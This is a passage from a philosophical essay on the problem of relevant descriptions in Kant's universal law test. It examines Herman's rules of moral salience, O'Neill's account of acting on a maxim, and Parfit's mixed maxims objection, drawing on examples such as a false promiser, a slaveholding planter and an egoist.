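If the rules came only from upbringing, they would have no more authority than table manners. Herman therefore tries to connect them with the moral law. She appeals to Kant's claim in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that our consciousness of the moral law is a "fact of reason", meaning that we are directly aware of being bound by it and cannot derive it from anything more basic.

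As Vaccarino Bremner reconstructs the argument, being aware of the moral law makes us aware of ourselves as moral agents. This draws our attention to the conditions of our agency, and so to the distinctive features of human agency. Human agents depend on what others tell them, for instance, and have bodies that others can injure. Wilson, in *Middle Theory, Inner Freedom, and Moral Health*, explains that Herman wants a "middle theory" between the abstract account of value and its application, to describe the particular vulnerabilities of human agents. On this view, deception is salient, unlike the date of a promise, because it interferes with something every human agent needs.

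O'Neill doubts that the passages about the fact of reason can support this. She thinks they concern the status of practical reason and have nothing to do with how we judge particular cases. Vaccarino Bremner adds that Kant's remarks lead straight to the universal law formula, which he calls the "Fundamental Law of Pure Practical Reason". So the moral law of which we are conscious may simply be the universal law formula. In that case, Herman would be deriving the rules from a formula that we cannot apply without them.

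These objections concern Herman's reading of Kant, and her argument could be sound even if Kant never had it in mind. The weakest step in her argument is from my agency to other people's. A swindler knows that his victims depend on what he tells them, because he makes his living from it. To see this as a reason against deceiving them, he must already accept that he ought to respect their agency. That idea is close to the humanity formula, which Tsu takes Herman to be using to decide what goes into the rules.

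This brings out the circularity in her proposal. We were supposed to learn from the universal law test that deceiving people for money is wrong. If we must know that deception needs a justification before we can write the maxim, we seem to have assumed the answer already. O'Neill develops this objection by asking what the categorical imperative is still needed for once we have the rules. She thinks Herman wavers between treating the rules as a preliminary to the test and as an independent basis for judgement. The second view would make the test redundant or at least less important.

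Herman's distinction between a rule and a duty gives her a partial answer. The landlord and the woman planning a party both know that they are deceiving someone, and the same rule applies to both, so the test has to distinguish between them. It may not do so correctly. Surprise parties would stop surprising anyone if everyone gave them, so on the practical reading the woman's maxim fails too. We excuse her because her husband will be glad about it later, but that reason is not part of the test.

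Even where the test gives the right result, the claim that deception needs a justification is already a moral one. It puts the burden of proof on the person who deceives, and the test only determines whether he has met it. So the circularity objection succeeds against anyone who believes that the universal law test can show which kinds of act are wrong without prior moral assumptions. The objection is much weaker against someone who uses the test to catch people making exceptions of themselves, which Korsgaard thought was its best use. The landlord already knows that he should not hide damp without a reason, and he only has to find out whether his reason is good enough.

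### A man who learned to see wrongly

A person can also learn the wrong rules. A planter who inherited the slave plantation he grew up on, for example, might have learned from his parents that stealing and breaking one's word are serious matters, and that a slave who runs away is missing property. When a man escapes, the planter's maxim would be "When my property goes missing, I will recover it, in order to keep my estate running." Everyone could act on this maxim, and the planter would want others to act on it too.

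He states his maxim as honestly as he can in the terms he grew up with, but it omits the most important fact, which is that he is going to force a person back into slavery. If he included that fact, he would have to ask whether he could will a law under which others might enslave him. He never reaches this question because he makes his mistake before he applies the test.

O'Neill asks what shows that the rules of moral salience pick out the descriptions that are really relevant. She thinks that if nothing does, we are close to relativism, since every society trains its children to notice what it cares about.

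Herman treats this as a central problem in her later work. Her Tanner lectures, *Moral Literacy* (Herman 1997), begin with the observation that people pick up their values from the society around them, including some from unjust institutions. Parents also pass on their faults. So people reach adulthood with values that may not be good enough for the moral problems they will face, yet we hold them responsible for how they deal with those problems.

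Herman's solution is to treat moral competence as a kind of literacy, a learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge. Someone who can recite the dates of the great operas but cannot hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. A literate person can also go beyond what she has learned. Herman thinks the standard of moral literacy is presumably the same in every community, although people can exercise the skill only in their local idiom.

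The most basic part of the skill is knowing the difference between persons and things. In a review of the 2007 book containing the lectures, Martin explains that for Herman anyone who has this skill must also use and develop it. People discover moral facts that their education did not cover. One of Herman's examples is the feminist analysis of pornography, which she thinks let people see and describe harms that were already there. Herman writes that "we must become trainers of ourselves", so a morally literate person watches for such discoveries and changes her outlook in response.

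The planter has this basic skill. He gives his slaves orders, punishes them for disobedience and worries that they may revolt, and nobody treats a plough this way. His own conduct therefore shows him that the runaway is a person, and he has a duty to think about what follows from that. Herman also argues that people ought to build a community of moral judgement that increasingly includes those who live by different values, and the planter could learn a good deal from the runaway.

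This reply is better than an appeal to the fact of reason because it starts from something the planter already believes. But it makes the distinction between persons and things, and the idea that persons have claims on us, the foundation of moral education. Martin calls this a markedly Kantian skill to begin with, and finds it unsurprising that Herman later concludes that moral literacy fits Kantian values well. The defence against a corrupt upbringing therefore makes the circularity worse, since it assumes even more moral content before the test is applied.

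Herman's criticism of Hume also raises a problem for her own rules. Hume relies on shared standards to correct our natural approval of other people's motives. Herman imagines a society where, by the shared standards, giving money to a charity shows moral concern and giving change to a beggar does not. People will find reasons for the distinction, and some of those reasons will be rationalisations that serve wealth or status. The same criticism applies to the planter's training, and to any rules that children learn from adults who benefit from them. Herman's only defence is that the rules have to fit the facts about human agency, and people can use those facts to criticise the training they received.

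It is also unclear how far to blame the planter for what he does not see. Brewer (2001), in *Rethinking our Maxims*, agrees with Herman and others that virtue requires internalised patterns of awareness. Brewer argues that this should change how Kantians think about maxims, and also raises questions about the scope and basis of our responsibility. If the planter's maxim leaves out the runaway's humanity because he has never learned to notice it, we can't accuse him of testing a maxim he knew to be incomplete. But we can still blame him for ignoring what his own dealings with his slaves should have taught him.

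### Giving up the procedure

Herman's most recent book on the subject, *The Moral Habitat* (2021), changes the problem more radically. Ameriks (2022) reports in a review that she now denies that there is a "categorical imperative procedure" at all. She thinks that duties form a system, and that we understand a duty by asking what it is for. The duties to tell the truth and keep promises, for example, protect people's ability to reason together, and we may make exceptions when they serve that value. Ameriks thinks this easily removes the worry about the murderer at the door.

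On this account, a detail is relevant if it affects whether the agent is serving the value behind the duty. Vaccarino Bremner (2023), in *Critical discussion of recent work in Kantian ethics*, mentions two examples from the book. If you repay a loan by cheque on the day your friend needs the money, but after the banks have closed, you have not done your duty, because the point of repaying on that day was to let her use the money. Giving someone a bottle of whisky can be wrong if he is a recovering alcoholic. A rule that banned times or personal details from maxims would remove the facts that make these acts wrong. Asking what the duty is for keeps those facts in the maxim while still excluding Flitcraft's name.

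Herman also has a new view of how we arrive at duties. She objects that attempts to derive them from Kant's formulas tend to be ad hoc and to rely on the results they should produce. Instead, she compares basic moral concepts to the categories in Kant's theory of knowledge, such as cause, which do not come from experience but make ordered experience possible. Vaccarino Bremner finds the comparison illuminating but doubts that it avoids the problem. Kant's categories need further rules before we can apply them to experience, so perhaps we can derive duties from the categorical imperative in a similar way.

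With the new view, Herman largely concedes the point made by critics of the universal law test. If we must understand the value behind a duty before we can describe an act correctly, then that value explains what is wrong with hiding the damp, and the landlord does not need to imagine every other landlord doing the same. Herman can accept this because she no longer believes that moral judgement consists in testing maxims. Someone who still wants to defend the test cannot use her later work to do so.

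According to Ameriks, Herman holds in the book that everyone has the capacity for a good will, even infants, but that societies can create fear and racial anxiety that stop people from using it properly. She distinguishes this capacity from what a person is able to do at a given moment. So the planter could learn to see what he is doing, but he may need better institutions as well as more careful thought.

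### Leaving salience to judgement

Vaccarino Bremner agrees with Herman that moral salience has a place in practical reasoning and that the categorical imperative cannot account for it alone. But she does not think we need special rules. Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) already contains a theory of how people find general concepts for particular cases, and she extends it to maxims.

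Kant distinguishes two uses of judgement. In determining judgement, we already have a general concept and ask whether a particular thing falls under it. In reflective judgement, we have only the particular thing and must look for the concept. In O'Neill's example, we see a bird and use determining judgement to ask whether it is a chaffinch, or reflective judgement to try to work out what sort of bird it is. Checking whether an act counts as a lie is like determining judgement, and working out how to describe what we are doing is like reflective judgement.

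Vaccarino Bremner's moral example is a dinner between two friends. Lamar has just lost his job, and Marisol spends the evening talking excitedly about her new career opportunities. Her maxim is to share her good news with a friend, which passes the universal law test and even seems to express a duty of friendship. Then she notices that Lamar is uncomfortable. She sees that her behaviour conflicts with being a good friend to him, and she redescribes what she was doing as bragging. She also learns that friendship requires her to pay attention to how things are going for Lamar.

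In this example, a general idea of friendship helps Marisol see that Lamar's discomfort matters, and his discomfort in turn gives her a more definite idea of what friendship requires. Vaccarino Bremner finds the same pattern in Kant's account of how we study living things. We begin with a general maxim, such as "nature does nothing in vain", and use it to guide our observations. When we examine an organism, we form a more specific maxim about how its parts serve one another, which makes the general one more definite.

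The same process can create new moral concepts. Members of a women's collective at Cornell University coined the term "sexual harassment" after discussing their experiences with one another. A woman who had thought of her behaviour as "poorly contained rage" could now describe it as fighting back against a harasser. The rules of moral salience she learned as a child would not have given her that description.

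Particularism has trouble explaining how adults correct a bad moral education. Dancy thinks that for us "it is probably too late" to acquire the right sensitivity, and McDowell says that a person with the wrong training would need something like a conversion. Vaccarino Bremner's account has the advantage of allowing for smaller steps. The planter might begin with an uneasy sense that "missing property" is an odd description of a man who has left a letter for his wife, and look for a better one.

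O'Neill denies that reflective judgement can do this. She thinks it applies to things that already exist, whereas practical judgement concerns acts that nobody has performed yet. Noticing that some children are bullying another child is important, but one still has to decide whether to intervene. Vaccarino Bremner answers that how we see a situation already guides what we do. Someone who judges that the children are bullying rather than teasing has a reason to step in, so the description is part of the practical question.

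Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, takes a position between them. Dunn disagrees with O'Neill and thinks we can reflect on a particular act before anyone performs it. Dunn also argues, against Herman and McDowell, that we judge the possible *act* and not the features of the situation, though our description of the act may include some of those features. We usually start with something fairly specific that we want to do, look for a maxim that captures it, and then ask whether everyone could act on that maxim. This is a plausible picture of how people deliberate, but the landlord can find at least two maxims that capture his plan for the bedroom wall, and Dunn's sequence does not determine which one he should test.

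Vaccarino Bremner's account has a related weakness. Marisol reaches the right description because she wants to be a good friend and is willing to take Lamar's discomfort seriously. But a man who wants to deceive Flitcraft can also reflect, and he may invent a concept that makes his plan sound better. Vaccarino Bremner answers that moral ideas such as humanity should guide reflection, and that nobody should treat a description as final. If so, reflective judgement explains how a person who already cares about others can improve a maxim, but it cannot force the deceiver to give up a description that suits him.

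## Testing only the maxim the agent actually acts on

The man who wants to deceive Flitcraft can keep redescribing his plan until some description passes the universal law test. In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill answers that the test applies to the maxim he actually acts on, and that redescribing his plan does not change that maxim.

### O'Neill's solution of 1975

In the introduction to the 2013 edition of *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill recalls having Anscombe as her tutor at Oxford and knowing the objection about relevant descriptions when she began the work. Her reply is in that edition's chapter *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions* (2013), which deals only with the universal law formula. O'Neill prefers this formula, which many readers consider the most sterile version of the categorical imperative, because the implications of a formal requirement are easier to work out,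 and if the formula leads nowhere, we can at least establish that precisely.

O'Neill finds her solution in the formula's wording. Kant tells us to act only on *that maxim* which we can will as a law, so the formula sets a condition on principles and also specifies which principle has to meet it. *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (Timmons 1997) quotes her as writing that the relevant principle is "the one on which the agent acts or proposes to act". Very few of the principles that cover an act guide the agent, and usually only one does.

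Acting on a principle means more than doing something that fits it. O'Neill explains that she saw principles as formal causes of action, not efficient ones. An efficient cause brings something about, as a spark starts a fire, whereas a formal cause gives a thing its shape, as a recipe shapes what a cook does. The cook's loaf may also be heavy enough to hold a door open, but she was not following instructions for making a doorstop. Similarly, the liar's promise fits a maxim about Flitcraft and Tuesday, but that maxim did not guide him.

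O'Neill's solution avoids the circularity in Herman's rules of moral salience. O'Neill excludes the date from the maxim because it did not guide the liar, and we can find that out without knowing whether lying is wrong.

### Would you have lied on a Wednesday?

One way to find out whether a detail belongs in someone's maxim is to ask whether they would still have acted without it, with everything else the same. The liar visited Flitcraft on a Tuesday in August. If he had run out of money a day later, he would have gone on Wednesday, and if Flitcraft had been away, he would have tried the lender next door. The table applies this check to several earlier examples.

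| Agent | Detail | Would they do the same without it? | In the maxim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liar | It is a Tuesday in August | Yes | No |
| The liar | The lender is Flitcraft | Yes | No |
| The liar | He needs money | No | Yes |
| MacGillicuddy, who robs banks | His name is MacGillicuddy | Yes | No |
| The woman who will not give blood | She has an inherited blood disorder | No | Yes |
| The doctor on the aeroplane | She is the only doctor aboard | No, she would leave it to a colleague who had not been drinking | Yes |

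The liar is left with the ordinary maxim of false promising, which fails. The check also distinguishes MacGillicuddy's name from the woman's blood disorder, which McCarty's argument could not do. It also explains why Perkins's rule against dates usually gives sensible results. The tennis player would play on a Monday if the courts were quiet then, so Sunday is not part of his principle.

The check removes too much, though, if it is applied mechanically. Suppose the liar had been able to repay. He would still have asked for the loan and promised to pay it back, so the check also removes his inability to repay from the maxim. His maxim becomes "When I need money, I will borrow it on a promise to repay", which passes the universal law test. This happens because the check keeps only the features that draw someone to a plan, and nobody is drawn to a loan by being unable to repay it.

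We can keep the lie in the maxim only if we also ask how the plan works. The man cannot repay, so he gets the money only because the lender falsely believes he will. He knows that deceiving the lender is his means, so the deception belongs in the description of what he does.

Known side effects are more difficult, because they neither attract the agent nor serve as means to his end. Suppose the man at the pump notices that somebody has poisoned the water but keeps pumping because he wants his wage. He would have pumped clean water just as willingly, and the poison does not help him earn his money. He seems to be acting on the maxim "When the cistern is low, I will pump water, in order to earn my wage." This maxim passes the test, even though acting on it here kills the household.

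A defender can reply that the man faced a new choice once he noticed the poison, and that he then acted on the principle of continuing to earn his wage whatever happened to the people who drank. This is plausible, but the man also noticed that it was raining and kept pumping anyway, and nobody would include the rain in his maxim. We include the poison because we think he ought to have responded to it, which is the kind of moral judgement that O'Neill's solution seemed not to need.

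### Underlying intentions

O'Neill developed her account of maxims in *Consistency in action* (1985, reprinted 1990). She begins by rejecting tests that depend on what people want, such as the question "what if everyone felt free to do it?", because a change in human desires could make any type of act pass them. Kant's formula does not mention anybody's wants, so O'Neill looks for inconsistency among the agent's own intentions.

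O'Neill now takes a maxim to be an underlying intention. In a passage quoted by Marcia Baron in *Reading Onora O'Neill*, she describes it as the intention that "guides and controls" other, more specific ones. (In a note to the reprint, she says she would no longer use the word "intention" in this way.) The landlord with the damp wall intends to paint the bedroom, push a wardrobe against the worst patch, and show the flat only on dry afternoons. These specific intentions all serve his underlying intention to find a tenant by hiding the damp, which would stay the same if the wardrobe were too wide and he used a bookcase instead.

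In *O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing*, Gary Banham (2012) restates the account so that the maxim expresses a general aim, and the agent adopts policies to pursue it in particular situations. The agent may never have put the aim into words, and might not be able to if asked. An observer cannot identify it from a single act either. We discover it by connecting several acts and asking what would make sense of them together.

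Noell Birondo argues in *Kantian Reasons for Reasons* that a person's maxim explains why their more immediate reasons move them, but is not itself their reason for acting. The landlord buys thick paint because it covers stains, and his maxim explains why covering stains matters to him.

Banham argues that objections based on "maxim-fiddling" fail because they apply the test to rigged maxims, which are merely policies, instead of to aims, and because they rest on the assumption that the test is meant to judge outward acts.

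O'Neill also sets out what it takes to intend something rationally. As Banham reports them, her requirements are that an agent should:

- intend whatever is indispensable to the aim;
- intend means that are sufficient for it, and look for some if none are available;
- intend the necessary and sufficient components of what they aim at;
- adopt policies that are consistent with one another;
- avoid policies whose foreseeable results conflict with the aim.

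These requirements give O'Neill an account of contradictions in the will. A law of never helping anyone conflicts with the first requirement, and she thinks a law of neglecting one's talents violates the requirement about sufficient means as well. In each case, what the agent is trying to achieve conflicts with what the law would leave available, so we cannot find the conflict without knowing the agent's underlying aim.

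Timmons complains that descriptions of an act and its circumstances can be more or less general, and that it is unclear how to settle on the appropriate level. Several underlying intentions might guide the visit to Flitcraft:

- When I need money, I will make false promises to lenders.
- When it pays me, I will deceive people.
- When I need money, I will borrow some.

The first two maxims fail the test and the last passes. O'Neill could say that the last leaves out how the man plans to borrow. But the same reply creates a problem in the case of Parfit's German civilian, who lies to the police to save Jews. His maxim passes if it is to shelter people from persecution, but it may fail if it is to lie to the police in order to shelter them, because the police would come to expect the lie.

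Willingness to use other means does not distinguish the civilian from the swindler. The civilian would gladly have saved people without lying, which might suggest that his lie is just one way of carrying out a more general intention and so is not part of his maxim. But the swindler would also gladly have got his money through an honest loan if one had been possible. O'Neill therefore needs some other way to decide which of an agent's nested intentions to test.

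### Agents who misread themselves

An agent can use O'Neill's solution only if he knows what his maxim is. Kant gives a reason to doubt that we know our maxims. He says in the *Groundwork* (4:407) that experience can never show with certainty that even one act was done from duty alone. However strictly we examine ourselves, a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause, and we like to flatter ourselves with nobler motives than we had.

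Suppose a manager dismisses a woman for being late ten times in a year. She had complained about him to his superiors two months earlier. He asks himself whether he would have dismissed anyone else with the same record, and sincerely answers yes. If he is wrong, he has tested a reasonable maxim about punctuality but acted on one about getting rid of people who complain.

His colleagues may be able to correct him. If four other people were late just as often and he dismissed none of them, his account of himself is probably false. Banham thinks we discover maxims this way, by looking at a person's acts together. The method works less well for one-off decisions, or before a pattern has developed.

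Kant's doubt is also limited to whether duty moved an agent whose act conformed to duty. Applying the universal law test often takes less self-knowledge than settling that question. The borrower may not know whether greed or the fear of looking poor is driving him, but he knows that he is about to lie to a lender to get money, and this is enough for his maxim to fail. The manager needs more self-knowledge because his hidden motive changes the purpose of the dismissal.

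Third, a person who is still deliberating can adopt a maxim as well as discover one. The manager can resolve to dismiss people only under a rule about lateness that he will apply to everybody, and then look at the records of the other four. If he finds himself making excuses for them, he has reason to suspect that his original plan was not really based on lateness. A determined self-deceiver will still find a difference between the cases, and no test that a person applies to himself can entirely prevent this.

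So opacity makes the test less reliable in use, but it does not show that the test gives the wrong verdict on the manager's real maxim. He tested a principle he was not acting on, while believing he had applied the test correctly.

### A thief who means it

The counterfactual check works against people who invent narrow maxims, but not against Parfit's whimsical kleptomaniac, who really would have left the woman's wallet alone if she had been eating cherries. He stole it because she was eating strawberries, so on O'Neill's 1975 account that detail belongs in his maxim, and the maxim passes the universal law test.

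A commenter on Banham's summary raised a similar objection, arguing that a deceiver's maxim is specific. Banham replied that the particular victim and situation belong to the deceiver's policy. The deceiver's aim is to reach some end by deceiving, assuming that deception is a permissible means. If we universalize this aim, the inconsistency reappears.

The same reply might work for the thief. Perhaps the strawberries are only today's whim, and his underlying maxim is to take other people's belongings whenever a whim strikes him. We can also check this by asking whether he would have robbed a man in a green hat who was feeding ducks, if he had woken up wanting to. If so, the wider maxim is really his, and it covers many more thefts. He could easily be the victim of other people's whims, so he will find it harder to will his maxim as a law.

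But suppose that no other theft has ever tempted him. He returns lost purses, pays his bills, and steals only when he sees strawberries and the end of Spinoza together. We have no evidence that he holds a wider maxim. If we attribute one to him anyway because the narrow one would pass, we are choosing a maxim for the result it would give, as the liar did.

A cleverer liar might try to become like this thief. He resolves to make false promises only on Tuesdays in August, and he keeps to it, even going hungry when he runs out of money on a Wednesday. He now passes the counterfactual check. On O'Neill's later account, we can respond by asking why he restricts himself to those days. If he does it to get his lies past the test, his underlying plan is to lie on whatever days will serve that purpose. Other people with the same plan could choose other days, presumably ones when they expected to need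 money. Lenders would then face false promises throughout the year, much as in Kant's original example.

O'Neill's 1975 solution is to test the principle an agent acts on, so it can't exclude the sincere eccentric, who really does act on his odd maxim. His case is a weak objection to the test as a guide for ordinary people, who rarely act on such maxims, but a better objection to the universal law formula as the supreme principle of morality. As Forschler argued about killing from hatred, a supreme principle has to cover unusual cases too.

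Sincere narrow maxims need not be eccentric either. The swindler who chose Flitcraft because Flitcraft's wife had just died may never lie to alert lenders, simply because he expects them to catch him. Since the bereavement guided his choice, it stays in his maxim, as it did under Herman's rules. If the maxim fails the test, it is again most likely to fail through a contradiction in the will.

### Deciding rightly and acting rightly

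A pharmacist puts the wrong label on a bottle. A nurse reads the label, checks the dose and gives the medicine to a patient in pain, who dies. Her maxim was to give the prescribed medicine to relieve pain, and it passes the test. She made no moral mistake, but she should not have given the patient what was in the bottle.

O'Neill accepts that the test cannot detect errors like this. According to Timmons, in 1975 O'Neill distinguished contexts of action, in which an agent decides what to do, from contexts of assessment, in which we judge the act from an idealised point of view. In contexts of action, nobody can do better than to act on a carefully vetted maxim that passes the test. She concludes that we learn from Kant's theory "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right".

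Timmons defines the difference in terms of whose beliefs matter:

- An act is **objectively right** if it really is right, whatever anyone believes about it.
- It is **weakly subjectively right** if the agent honestly believes that it is objectively right.
- It is **strongly subjectively right** if the agent holds that belief rationally.

The nurse's act was strongly subjectively right, because she had good grounds for believing she was giving the right medicine. If she had not bothered to read the label, her belief might have been just as honest, but the act would have been only weakly subjectively right. Timmons takes O'Neill to claim that the test can establish strong subjective rightness.

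The planter who wants to recover his "missing property" is a harder case for her. He honestly believes that he is entitled to send men after the runaway, and his maxim passes the test, as the nurse's does. If Herman is right that the planter's dealings with his slaves show him that they are persons, he does not rationally believe that he is entitled to do this, so his act is not strongly subjectively right. We therefore have to rely on the vetting before the test to tell the two cases apart.

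O'Neill asks agents to guard against ignorance, bias and self-deception when they form their maxims. Timmons doubts, in a footnote, that she is entitled to give this advice. It is harmless that the nurse does not know which nerve cells are firing as she lifts the bottle, but it is not harmless that she does not know what the bottle contains. To vet a maxim, an agent has to know which kinds of ignorance matter morally, and O'Neill had concluded that nobody had a satisfactory account of that.

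She could answer that the agent's own purpose supplies part of the account. The nurse wants to relieve pain, so she has a reason to find out what is in the bottle and no reason to study her nerve cells. This answer covers mistakes that would defeat the agent's purpose, but it does not cover the planter's. He wants to keep his estate running, and he can do that without ever correcting his view of the man he is hunting. In her 2004 essay, O'Neill herself asks how we should judge people who miss morally significant descriptions of what they do, and how we could know that we are not missing some ourselves.

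Timmons calls O'Neill's position quite a retreat from what Kant's theory seems to promise. O'Neill adopted it only after considering and rejecting several ways to identify objectively relevant descriptions. Timmons thinks Kant's humanity formula can identify these descriptions, so no retreat is necessary.

The retreat protects the test from some counterexamples. O'Neill says that ignorance, bias and self-deception cannot produce counterexamples to Kant's theory, and this is true if the theory is only meant to tell us how to decide. The planter's maxim is then badly vetted rather than a false positive. But on this view the test cannot determine whether anyone may force the man he recaptures back into slavery, which matters more to that man than whether the planter decided carefully.

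By 1985 O'Neill had changed her account and held that the test primarily distinguishes acts that have moral worth from acts that lack it. Baron agrees with her that the test applies to maxims, but objects to this claim. Kant describes a shopkeeper who treats his customers honestly to protect his reputation. Everyone can act on that maxim, so it passes, yet Kant denies that the shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth, because the shopkeeper does not act from duty.

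Baron's objection is convincing if O'Neill means that every act on a passing maxim has moral worth. Baron notices a weaker reading, on which passing shows only that the act is not morally *unworthy*. That reading fits the shopkeeper example and requires the test to show much less. Baron also wonders why the test should be a guide to moral worth rather than permissibility, once we accept that an act's rightness can depend on the agent's aim as well as its outward features.

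### The most general maxim one can know

In *How to Solve the Problem of False Positives Abductively*, Kirschbaum uses the difficulty of knowing one's maxim to argue against narrow maxims. Kirschbaum thinks that we can know maxims only by abduction, or inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash and a fever.

Kirschbaum argues that maxims are premises in practical reasoning. From them we conclude that we have a reason to do something, so they explain why we have that reason. We know such explanations by inferring the best one, and more universal explanations are better, so we can know only the most universal version of a maxim. Kirschbaum interprets the categorical imperative as requiring that we be able to *know* the premises of our practical reasoning, not merely believe them. A maxim about Flitcraft and Tuesday is too specific to meet this requirement.

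The weakest step is the claim that more universal explanations are better, because a good explanation also has to account for what the agent would not have done. "He wanted something" covers more of human behaviour than "he needed money and was prepared to lie for it", but it is a worse explanation of the visit to Flitcraft because it doesn't show why the man went to a lender rather than a concert.

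To take this into account, a modest version of the proposal could use the most general maxim that still explains what the agent does and doesn't do. The man who lied to Flitcraft would have lied on other days and to other lenders, so his maxim would be the ordinary one of false promising. The kleptomaniac's maxim would still mention strawberries, because no broader maxim explains why he ignored the woman with the cherries. The modest version therefore gives the same results as the counterfactual check and has the same difficulty with a sincere eccentric.

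Kirschbaum goes much further. In his scheme, practical reasoning has two premises. The first is that a particular action is the sole means to maximize the agent's ends. The second is that, if so, the agent has a reason to perform it. He holds that the second premise has a single universal formulation, which covers every action, end and agent, and that all the demands of the categorical imperative follow from it. Because this formulation contains no details, nobody can tailor it to pass the test.

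But everyone who reasons about means and ends relies on that premise, including the nurse, the landlord and the kleptomaniac. If the test examines nothing else, it must give all of them the same verdict, so either the theft is permissible or giving the medicine is forbidden. It is also unclear how the premise could yield any particular duty, because it connects means with ends without restricting either.

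Kirschbaum could look for the differences between these people in his other premise, which is about the particular action and the ends it serves. But that premise could describe the same action in more than one way. The kleptomaniac could call it taking a wallet, or taking a wallet from a woman in white who is eating strawberries, and we would again need a way to choose between these descriptions.

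## From the verdict on a maxim to a verdict on the act

Even if we know the maxim on which a man really acts, and the universal law test judges that maxim correctly, we may still not know whether his act is permissible. Take an egoist who owes his neighbour £500. His policy is to do whatever is best for himself, and he cannot will that everyone live by it, because other people would then rob him whenever it benefited them. He repays the debt because a reputation for honesty is useful to him. Repaying it is what he should do, even though his maxim fails the test.

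### The Mixed Maxims Objection

Parfit made cases like this into an objection to Kant's formula in *On What Matters* (2011). He calls a maxim mixed if acting on it is sometimes wrong and sometimes not. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, restates the objection with an egoist who pays his debts to protect his reputation and saves a drowning child in the hope of a reward. We can set out the argument like this:

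1. An act is wrong if the agent does it on a maxim that he cannot will as a universal law.
2. The egoist cannot will that everyone do whatever is best for themselves.
3. He repays his debt on that maxim.
4. So it is wrong for him to repay his debt.
5. But it is not wrong for him to repay his debt.

Since the last two lines contradict each other, one of the first three must be false. Hardly any Kantian would say that the egoist can will his law, and he acts on his maxim by stipulation, so the first line is the remaining candidate.

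*The mixed maxims objection to Kant* divides this line into two claims. The first is that if we cannot will a maxim as a universal law, an act done on it *can* be wrong. The second is that if an act done on a maxim can be wrong, *every* act done on it is wrong. Parfit objects to the second claim. Another of his examples is the maxim of never lying, which is mostly harmless but leads to a wrong act when only a lie would save someone's life. Whether this maxim passes or fails, the test gives the wrong result for some acts done on it. If it fails, a man who truthfully tells a stranger the time because he never lies counts as acting wrongly. If it passes, and passing makes an act permissible, he may tell a murderer where to find his victim.

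A verdict on a maxim is difficult to turn into a verdict on an act because maxims and acts do not correspond one to one. The egoist's maxim can lead him to repay a debt on Friday and steal a bicycle on Saturday. One act can also come from different maxims, as when Kant's shopkeeper charges a fair price either to protect his reputation or because justice requires it. *Maxims responsibility and causal laws* argues that a maxim must therefore show whether the agent performs the act for its own sake or for some further end, but the shopkeeper's act is the same in either case.

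The humanity formula has the same problem as the universal law formula. In the lectures that became *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) describes a gangster who regards the woman who sells him coffee as he regards a vending machine, and who would rob her if it were worth the trouble. He treats her merely as a means, which the humanity formula forbids, but he does nothing wrong when he pays for his coffee. Parfit argues that condemning only harmful acts that treat people merely as means would not solve the problem, because the gangster could justifiably bruise a stranger's leg if that were the only way to save his own child's life, even though he cares nothing for the stranger.

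### The egoist puts on a coat

Hoesch and Sticker distinguish three complaints a critic might have in mind. The one Parfit makes most often is that Kant's formula implies that plainly permissible acts, such as repaying the £500, are wrong. The complaint about tennis players and toy trains was that the formula misjudges *maxims*. These complaints differ because a formula could judge every maxim correctly and still be wrong about some acts.

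Hoesch and Sticker answer, as Thomas Pogge and Sven Nyholm do, that the formula tests maxims and does not directly determine whether acts are right. It may be wrong to act on a maxim even though some of the acts it leads to are right. For example, a judge should not decide cases by tossing a coin, but about half of the verdicts he reaches that way may be correct.

Parfit expected this answer. He distinguishes what a person is doing from "his doing of it", which includes his motive, and objects that the formula gets the second wrong too. When the egoist puts on a warmer coat in the cold because that is best for him, Parfit thinks he is not acting wrongly in any sense. He thinks the same about a man who jumps into a river to save a child, hoping for a reward, when the current is so dangerous that nobody has a duty to try.

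Hoesch and Sticker disagree. They imagine that the egoist is about to take medicine for a cold when he learns that a dying person needs it. He would take it anyway. Likewise, the man at the river would throw a child in if rescuing the child would earn him enough. Each is acting on a policy that would make him do something terrible in other circumstances, and Hoesch and Sticker think this makes his actual conduct defective. They also deny that the rescuer would have to give up his policy and let the child drown. He could seek rewards on condition that he does not violate anyone's rights.

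They support this with an example about remorse. An egoist who later reforms may be ashamed of having been willing to kill for money, even if he never had occasion to do it. Herman makes a similar point about a gangster in her reply to Parfit. This is a good reason to assess people's policies as well as their acts. But it gives us little reason to say that the egoist acted wrongly when he put on a coat, since he regrets what he was prepared to do and nobody expects him to apologise for wearing the coat.

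Hoesch and Sticker take most seriously the complaint that the formula may not let us judge acts. Suppose the egoist asks whether he may keep the £500. If we can tell him only that his maxim is bad, he still doesn't know what to do with the money, because the same bad maxim could lead him to keep it or to give it back.

### Ways of getting from a maxim to an act

Kantians could accept that the formula gives no verdict on acts and say that ethics is about maxims. Hoesch and Sticker find this view in some of O'Neill's work, where judgements about acts are secondary and follow from what a person with a morally worthy maxim would do. They object that Kant often says which acts are permissible. They also think we sometimes care more about the act than the maxim. If a child is drowning in a shallow pond, for example, it matters most that somebody pulls her out.

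Another solution is to make maxims as specific as acts. On what Hoesch and Sticker call the **Morally Relevant Description Reading**, a maxim describes one intended act in one situation and includes all and only the morally relevant properties of both. The egoist's maxim then passes the test, because it is roughly to repay money he owes to someone who is expecting it. Parfit prefers this solution. He argues in *Responses* that whether an act is contrary to duty cannot depend on the policy behind it, so Kant's formula should stop referring to policies. He compares this change to throwing a ship's cargo overboard to save the passengers and crew.

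Hoesch and Sticker think his reading leaves out too much. On this reading, a man who saves a drowning child for a reward has the same maxim as a man who saves her out of duty, so we can no longer criticise the first man's policy, which would also lead him to throw her into the water for a reward.

"False Positives, False Negatives and the Description of Maxims in Kant's Universal Law Test" defends a third solution, the **Any-Permissible-Maxim Reading**, taken from Pogge and Nyholm. It keeps maxims as policies and counts an act as permissible if and only if someone *could* do it on at least one permissible maxim. The egoist may repay his neighbour because he could have done so on the maxim of paying what he owes. His own maxim remains impermissible, so we can still criticise him for it.

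### An excuse that nobody has to believe

In this simple form, the reading brings back the problem of the rigged maxim. Suppose a man steals the wallet of Parfit's woman in white only because he wants the money. He *could* have stolen it on the kleptomaniac's maxim about strawberries, which passes because it applies so rarely (the Rarity Objection). The reading therefore permits his theft too.

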